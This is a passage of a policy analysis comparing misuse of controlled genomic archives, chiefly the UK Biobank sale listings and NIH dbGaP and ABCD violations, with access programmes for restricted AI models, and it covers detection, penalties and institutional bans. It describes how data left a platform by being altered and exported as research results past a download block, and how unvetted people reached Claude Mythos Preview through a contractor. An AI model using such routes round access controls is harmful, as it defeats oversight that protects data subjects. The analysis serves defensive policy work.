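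The risk would have been smaller if fewer researchers had held copies. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which its board set up after the later sale listings, reported in June 2026 that about 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data under the old system. About 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies. Some may have deleted the data without confirming it, but UK Biobank couldn't tell which.

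Collins told participants that there had been no hack or data breach and no cause for concern, since the leaked records contained no names, addresses or exact dates of birth. Rocher and Morley reply that a combination of ordinary health and demographic facts is often unique to one person. For example, the Guardian found a volunteer's record using two facts about her.

Collins objected that the volunteer had supplied those facts herself, which is a fair point about the experiment. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which an outsider identified someone without their cooperation. But a relative or colleague may already know similar facts, so removing names gives only partial protection.

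AI companies could face a similar problem when approved users share their work. A penetration tester might publish a project's code and accidentally include a working exploit that the model wrote. The company could search public sites for the exploit, but might no longer have the conversation needed to link it to an account.

### Health records for sale

On 14 April 2026, a month after the Guardian published its investigation, an unnamed researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba.

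UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or access to summary figures that were already public, but three appeared to offer records on individual participants. The Oversight Committee's report, dated 1 June, is the fullest account of what happened, but it relies heavily on explanations from the hospitals involved, which UK Biobank could not verify.

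For the first listing, staff posed as a buyer and persuaded the seller to send screenshots. They compared these with UK Biobank's systems and traced the data to an approved project. Coded participant identifiers also helped them trace the second listing. These identifiers served much the same purpose as the hidden marks Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for pathogen data.

| Listing | What investigators obtained | Where they traced it | Explanation |
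|---|---|---|---|
| First | Screenshots from the seller | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's login |
| Second | A screenshot in the listing, then a dataset from the seller | The screenshot to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital; the dataset to a different project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None by June |
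| Third | An extract of the data | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account |

A British minister told Parliament that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers, according to the German broadcaster DW. The committee reported that the first listing advertised records on all 500,000, including their diagnosis codes, but that the screenshots UK Biobank obtained from the seller showed only a subset.

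UK Biobank and the government believe that nobody bought the data through the three listings. That seems plausible, since Alibaba removed the listings quickly after the government contacted it. But sellers on Xianyu deliver data through other channels, so a deal made elsewhere might have left no record on the marketplace.

If the hospitals' explanations are correct, the people behind the first and third listings were not approved to use UK Biobank's data. They worked or studied at approved institutions and used approved researchers' accounts. UK Biobank had run background checks on the registered researchers, but those checks did not screen anyone else who used their accounts.

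UK Biobank had already introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This helps keep out a stranger with a stolen password but is much less effective when an account holder lets a colleague in. It is unclear from the published description whether the registered researchers lent their accounts or lost control of them.

UK Biobank also required each institution to confirm once a year that everyone with access was properly registered. An institution that didn't know about a shared account could have honestly confirmed this. Hardware keys for AI accounts have the same weakness, since a member can lend a colleague the key along with an unlocked computer.

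### How data left a platform built to hold them

UK Biobank opened its online research platform to all researchers in 2021. Researchers could never download the whole genomes stored there, but they could download most other data until mid-2024. UK Biobank then made the platform the default for nearly all research and blocked downloads of its original data files. By the end of August 2024, its contractor had applied this block to thousands of existing project workspaces.

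Researchers needed to take their results away to publish them, so UK Biobank's platform let them download files they had created, such as tables of results. UK Biobank prohibited researchers from including records on individual participants in these files and reminded them of this in training. But no system checked the files' contents before researchers downloaded them.

The committee believes that the people behind the listings altered participant data inside the platform and then exported the altered data as if they were research results. The block on downloads applied to UK Biobank's original files, so it did not stop users from exporting a new file that contained much the same information.

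UK Biobank knew that its platform could not check outgoing files. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs England's health service, not to add family doctors' records until it could. The platform already held hospital diagnoses and other sensitive data, and researchers could continue to use these without the check.

The delay had mainly practical causes. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to build an automated system. It started looking for suppliers in February 2026 and expected to finish in 2027. In the meantime, it accepted the risk that data would be lost or publicly released, which it had already identified as its most serious strategic risk.

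It could probably have reduced that risk sooner without hiring 80 people, for example by having staff check only the largest files or those from unusual downloads. A determined thief might have split the data into smaller files, but this would have taken more effort and given staff more chances to notice.

UK Biobank closed the platform after the discovery. The platform was reopening in stages by December, according to a notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

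An AI company would find it much harder to check outgoing files. UK Biobank can look for tables with a row for each participant, which very few researchers need to export. An AI company's approved penetration testers are supposed to receive working exploits, so the company can't block every exploit without making the access useless.

### Why monitoring missed the listings

UK Biobank had two other ways to catch the sellers. Its platform contractor looked for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, and sent alerts after the event. Another company searched the public internet and the dark web for leaked data. Neither alerted UK Biobank to the listings.

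An independent expert the committee hired concluded that UK Biobank might not have learned of the sales without the anonymous email. The daily searches Collins had described a month earlier covered sites where researchers share code, so they wouldn't have found a listing on a shopping site. UK Biobank also had to ask colleagues at the China Kadoorie Biobank for help with Chinese, which suggests it was poorly prepared to search Chinese websites.

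The committee doesn't give dates for the exports, so outsiders can't tell how long the data were at risk. UK Biobank was still reviewing archived logs going back to mid-2024, and the committee warned that the logs might be incomplete. If the sellers disguised their files to get around the block introduced in August 2024, they must have exported them in the roughly 20 months between then and the email.

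Even that estimate is uncertain, because the Second Xiangya Hospital project had downloaded data to its own computers under the older rules. Some of the data on offer could have come from those legitimate downloads. The hospital, however, said the postgraduate had exported the data from the platform.

On 25 April UK Biobank received a second anonymous report, about a Chinese company that sells training in medical data analysis. UK Biobank couldn't link the sample dataset it received to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University and asked the university to explain.

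People who work near the misuse may therefore be more useful than another automated search. Both informants wanted to stay anonymous, which is understandable if they were reporting colleagues or competitors. AI companies should make it easy for a member's employees to report misuse without telling their employer first, because under its current biology terms OpenAI relies on the customer organisation to pass on what it discovers.

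Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank listings to argue that archives need to keep overseeing data after they approve access. The known facts support this, because nothing in the committee's report shows that UK Biobank was wrong to approve the original projects. But the first review also matters, since NIH could have avoided giving Pesta the ABCD data by waiting for the result of its own investigation.

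### A restricted model reached through a contractor

The best-known failure in an AI access programme also happened in April 2026, when people Anthropic had not vetted used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. Accounts of who they were and what they did with the model come from press reports, so they are weaker evidence than the UK Biobank report, which at least identifies the projects involved and explains how investigators traced them.

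Even this outline shows a limit of vetting. Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but the people involved didn't have to deceive whoever made that choice, so a stricter application form for Project Glasswing would have made no difference.

Genomic archives face the same kind of risk when they rely on contractors. For instance, a US software company runs UK Biobank's platform on a cloud provider's computers. Every organisation that can reach the data or model needs its own controls on staff and accounts, even if it never applies for access as a user.

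AI companies could reduce the risk by giving contractors access to a restricted model only when a task requires it, and by holding them to the same account and logging rules as approved customers. It makes little sense to require hardware keys and named users from a security firm if a contractor has less secure access to the same model.

### Misuse by approved members of AI programmes

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of an approved member misusing one of the AI programmes, but this is weak evidence that the programmes are safe.

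The programmes are very new. Anthropic opened its current three-tier cyber programme two months ago, in October 2026. If a member misled the company that month and the company took as long to discover it as NIH did in the Philadelphia case, it would not find out until March 2028.

A small number of approvals could also produce a clean record by luck. Suppose a programme had approved 1,000 applicants and had the same rate of known incidents per approval as NIH. The chance that it would have had no known incident is

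(1 − 63/92,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

The chance of a clean record would therefore be about even, or about 71% if only half as many incidents became known. These figures are illustrative, because an NIH approval and an AI account carry different risks, and the number of AI approvals isn't public.

Misuse of an AI model may also be harder for outsiders to detect. The genomic cases came to light after someone published a paper, posted a file or advertised data for sale, but the victim of an exploit may have no way of knowing that an AI model wrote it.

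An AI company might have better evidence in its logs, but it doesn't have to publish what it finds. The Times could count NIH's 63 incidents because government records of them existed. AI companies could make their safety records more informative by publishing the number of confirmed incidents each year, the number of approved users, and the share of flagged activity that somebody investigated.

Outside researchers exposed both the ABCD misuse and the sale listings, whereas UK Biobank found the first code leak itself.

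| Case | Failed check | Time to discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia children's data | Review of the stated purpose | About 17 months after the application; one month after publication | NIH acted after the group published its paper |
| ABCD data, shared by Pesta | Review of the applicant's record; ban on sharing | Unknown | A researcher who saw social media posts alerted the study |
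| ABCD data, obtained from China | Check of the applicant's affiliation | Unknown | Not public |
| UK Biobank records posted with code | Researchers' own checks before publication | Varied; first leak found in 2022 | UK Biobank found the first leak; the Guardian revealed the scale |
| UK Biobank sale listings | Control of accounts; no check on outgoing files | Unknown; possibly up to 20 months after export | An anonymous researcher |
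| Claude Mythos Preview | Control of access through a contractor | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

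## Penalties and remedies after misuse

An archive or AI company that discovers misuse can suspend the user, ban the user or their whole institution, tell the user's employer, demand that the user destroy data, or sue for breach of contract. Regulators and prosecutors can also act if the misuse broke the law. NIH has mostly imposed short suspensions and asked people to delete files.

Archives' contracts give users little detail about the penalties for misuse. Under NIH's current user agreement, a user who commits a violation involving one dataset can lose access to all of NIH's controlled genomic data. An institution that repeatedly breaks the rules or ignores NIH's requests faces "further compliance measures", which the agreement doesn't define. According to *Considerations for an integrated population health databank in Africa* (2021), most data sharing agreements don't mention the consequences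 of a violation.

The committee members and experts interviewed for *Who should have access to genomic data* found existing sanctions and enforcement procedures unclear. Shabani and colleagues want proportionate penalties for both data suppliers and data users. Joly, Zeps and Knoppers (2011), in *Genomic databases access agreements*, argued that users should be able to predict which conduct an archive will treat as unacceptable.

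### NIH's usual penalties

By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. The *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists the action NIH took in each case.

Approved users committed only 17 of the 38 violations. Most of the others were mistakes by NIH, its committees or the researchers who had supplied the data. In one case, a researcher submitted data from 77 people who hadn't agreed to broad sharing, and NIH had to ask 64 users to destroy their copies.

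NIH suspended 14 of the 17 users for fixed periods:

| What the user did | Cases | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed unencrypted data to other approved users | 1 | 1 month |
| Put data on a cloud service, which the rules didn't then allow | 1 | 2 months |
| Did research outside the approved request | 5 | 3 months |
| Posted information about participants on a public website | 1 | 3 months |
| Did unapproved research that also broke the data use limitation | 2 | 6 months |
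| Put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them | 1 | 6 months |
| Published or presented results before an embargo ended | 3 | 6 months |

In the other three cases, NIH settled for a warning, the destruction of the data or the withdrawal of a conference abstract. All 14 suspended users could reapply afterwards, and the list includes no permanent bans or bans on institutions.

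The penalties for unapproved research make sense, because NIH doubled the suspension when the research also went against what participants had agreed to. The embargo penalties are harder to defend. An embargo gives the scientists who collected the data time to publish first, and NIH says that breaking one doesn't affect participants' protection. But presenting results at a conference before the embargo ended led to a suspension twice as long as posting participants' information online did. The case summaries give little detail, so the posted information may have been fairly harmless.

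Self-reporting seems to have done little to reduce the penalty. One researcher who noticed and reported their own unapproved research got a three-month suspension, the same as four others who had also gone beyond their approved requests. NIH doesn't explain how it learned of those four cases, so some may have been self-reported too.

The New York Times later counted at least 63 incidents among more than 92,000 approvals. If both counts use the same definition, the rate fell from about one incident per 1,100 approvals before July 2018 to about one per 2,000 afterward (about 25 incidents in roughly 50,000 approvals). Users may have become more careful, or NIH may have been catching a smaller share of violations.

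The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA 2022) urged NIH to adopt audits and stringent civil and criminal penalties. Criminal penalties might suit someone who sells data, but most violations on NIH's list were mistakes or minor breaches.

### After the ABCD misuse

Bryan Pesta, the professor who misled NIH about his research, received a much harsher penalty than losing access for six months. NIH notified his university, and an investigation confirmed the misuse, according to the ABCD Study's letter to families. NIH then revoked his access and told him to delete all his ABCD data. It also barred him from using other studies' data, according to the ABCD Study scientists' reply to the Times.

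Cleveland State University dismissed him, and the dispute went to court. NIH can't dismiss a university's professor, so it depended on his employer to impose the heaviest penalty. The litigation also uncovered evidence, including the group's emails, that NIH's reporting system had missed.

None of this recovered the data. NIH ordered Pesta to delete his copy, but the order didn't cover the copy he had given to an associate, who later posted results online. The study's leaders raised the problem with journal editors and published guidelines for responsible use, but they couldn't force bloggers to remove posts.

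NIH has since moved the ABCD data to a new platform with a stricter application process. Applicants must complete training, belong to an approved institution and have no history of data misuse or scientific misconduct, according to the ABCD Study's answers to families' questions. The rule about past misuse or misconduct might not have stopped Pesta, because NIH was still investigating him when it approved his request for the ABCD data.

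### UK Biobank's bans, closure and recall

UK Biobank responded to the sale listings mainly by acting against institutions. By June 2026 it had banned four Chinese hospitals: Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji. It also planned to make Second Xiangya close all its approved projects and confirm that it had deleted the data.

Removing the listings took about a week. UK Biobank wrote to Alibaba and three of the institutions by 17 April, three days after the anonymous warning, and asked the British government for help on 20 April. By the next morning, the listings it had reported seemed to be gone. A few new ones appeared, and Alibaba removed those too, then set up automatic searches for more. The seller may still have the file, since a takedown removes only the advertisement.

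Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed a crime. A regulator can investigate people who never signed UK Biobank's contract, such as the postgraduate who used a colleague's login. Enforcing a British penalty against a seller in China would be much harder.

On 23 April, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone, at the government's request. It emailed 28,582 researchers and stopped analyses that were already running. It expected to reopen in early May but was still reopening in December. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and delays to funded projects. The closure was meant to fix a security gap rather than punish anyone, but it mostly hurt people who had followed the rules.

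In June, UK Biobank set out to recall data that legitimate researchers had downloaded in earlier years (Moran, 2026, *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*), but it can only ask institutions to delete their copies. Besides the roughly 700 institutions that had never confirmed deletion, about 1,200 projects still held downloaded data in April under agreements that would expire by April 2027.

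UK Biobank's contract also allows it to audit deletions, and its Oversight Committee recommended doing so, starting with the riskiest cases. An auditor might find a forgotten copy on a hospital server but would probably miss one on a former student's memory stick.

UK Biobank also told its participants what had happened, which the ABCD Study's leaders had chosen not to do. It contacted about 425,000 people by email or post. By 22 May, 158 of them, fewer than one in 2,500, had confirmed they were withdrawing. The committee found that participants were most upset about learning of the incident from the news, and that the tone of their messages improved once UK Biobank had written to them.

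These results weaken the ABCD leaders' argument for silence, although the two groups differ somewhat. UK Biobank's volunteers are adults who read about an attempted sale, whereas many of the ABCD participants were children and the news concerned claims about race and intelligence.

### What AI companies' terms allow

OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end a customer's access without a refund, ask for more documents, add new conditions or go to court. A false or outdated answer on the application form is a serious breach of contract, so OpenAI can remove a customer for lying without proving that the customer did anything harmful with the model. If OpenAI's logs are incomplete, lying may be much easier to prove than harmful use.

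The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If an employee of an approved biotech company used the company's access in breach of the terms, and the people harmed won $10 million from OpenAI in court, the company would have to reimburse OpenAI for the award and reasonable legal fees. NIH's agreement has no such clause, so each side bears its own losses.

An indemnity gives the customer a strong reason to supervise its staff. But it protects OpenAI rather than the victims, and it is worth only as much as the customer can pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank couldn't cover a $10 million judgment. The clause also exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to it.

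Anthropic's guide to its cyber programme names one specific ground for removal, serving customers through an unapproved product or service. For other violations, Anthropic relies on its general right to narrow or withdraw access. It has not published a scale of penalties. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but the guide gives no waiting period for removed members.

Discretion over penalties lets a company respond quickly to kinds of misuse that nobody predicted, but it means an honest security firm can't tell whether an accidental breach would bring a warning or permanently end its access. NIH's list of past cases gives researchers a rough idea of what to expect, and AI companies could publish a similar list without naming customers.

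Neither OpenAI's biology terms nor Anthropic's guide provides for public notices of removals or for warning other AI companies, so someone Anthropic removed could apply to OpenAI the next day. The African databank review cites a proposal to bar violators and report them to their employers, funders and other databanks. An AI version could work like the shared list that Feldman and colleagues propose, but it would need a high standard of proof and a way to challenge entries, because a mistake would shut someone out of several companies' models.

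Cutting off access doesn't take back the answers a member already has. If a member has used the model to write an exploit, a company that still has the conversation can warn the vulnerable software's maintainers so they can fix it. There is no similar fix for a leaked genome or a dangerous biological method, though a company whose model revealed such a method could at least alert the health authorities.

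### When a penalty deters

For someone who weighs costs against benefits, a penalty deters misuse only if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the cost of the penalty and *G* is the gain from the misuse. The chance of detection therefore has to be higher than *G*/*L*. The table uses invented figures and gives everyone the same gain, $20,000, which they keep even if they are caught.

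| Person and penalty | Cost if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist who loses access for six months | $30,000 | More than 67% |
| Scientist who loses their job | $500,000 | More than 4% |
| Criminal who loses an account opened under a false identity | $2,000 | No chance is high enough |

A career scientist could lose a reputation, a salary and perhaps a pension, so even a small risk of dismissal can outweigh the benefit of a forbidden study. A criminal using a false identity loses only the price of another one. Even if the company caught every such criminal, each would still make a profit of $18,000.

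Longer bans wouldn't deter the criminal, because they would apply only to a fake identity. The company could instead make a new identity more expensive. Anthropic already does this to some extent by requiring smaller testing firms without other credentials to have been registered for at least a year. The company could also reduce the criminal's gain by stopping the misuse sooner. If early detection reduced the gain to $1,000, a $2,000 loss would deter the criminal as long as the chance of detection was above 50%.

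Not everyone calculates like this. Pesta had a professorship to lose, and he still gave the ABCD data to an unauthorized person. A researcher may think detection is unlikely, may not see the work as wrong, or may care more about the result than the job. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as uploading the wrong folder.

Harsh penalties can make mistakes harder to find. Suppose a researcher accidentally breaks a rule and expects a three-month suspension for reporting it. If they keep quiet, they have a 10% chance of getting caught and losing access for six months. That is an expected loss of about 18 days, so a selfish researcher would say nothing. To change that with penalties alone, the archive would need a suspension of more than 30 months for hiding a breach. It would be simpler to give only a warning to people who promptly report an honest mistake.

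### Punishing an institution for one member

The case for holding institutions responsible is fairly strong because they sign the agreement, control their staff's accounts and can discipline people whom an archive's staff have never met. Shabani and colleagues also want users' home institutions to take an active part in overseeing data use, because those institutions are ultimately responsible if something goes wrong.

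A ban on a whole hospital also punishes researchers who had nothing to do with the misuse. The boundary of such a ban can be somewhat arbitrary. Second Xiangya Hospital is part of Central South University, which has its own UK Biobank projects. UK Biobank banned the hospital but asked the university only for assurances, so researchers at the hospital lost access while those elsewhere in the university could keep it.

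Over the second listing, UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union after tracing a screenshot to their joint project, but it traced the dataset on offer to Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June it had written to Shanghai Ninth for an explanation, but the committee's report mentions no ban on that hospital. UK Biobank may revisit the two bans when its investigation ends. Cutting off access during an investigation is reasonable when data may still be leaking, but calling it a suspension would be fairer until the facts are clear.

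Banning an institution prevents further leaks through its accounts and may push other institutions to check who is using theirs. But a ban can have little effect on the person responsible, such as a temporary employee who sells data and then leaves the institution. Institutions also have less reason to cooperate if they expect to be banned whatever they do. UK Biobank banned Tongji Hospital even though the hospital identified the person who had exported the data, reviewed its stored data and inspected that person's devices.

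NIH's approach to institutions has become more measured in at least one respect. Under NIH's 2015 model agreement, a researcher who failed to renew or close a project could lose access to all current data, and NIH could stop the researcher's associated staff and collaborators from making new requests. The current agreement drops that wording and reserves further measures against an institution for repeated violations or a failure to respond.

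AI companies could follow the same order. If one member of a 75-person security team misuses a model, the AI company could first suspend that person and the workspace they used, then ask the employer to investigate. It could remove the whole team if the employer refused, hid evidence or let the same thing happen again. Removing everyone straight away would make sense if the company couldn't tell who was responsible and the misuse was continuing. But the team may be protecting a hospital or a bank, and removing everyone would make its patients or customers less safe because of one employee's misuse.
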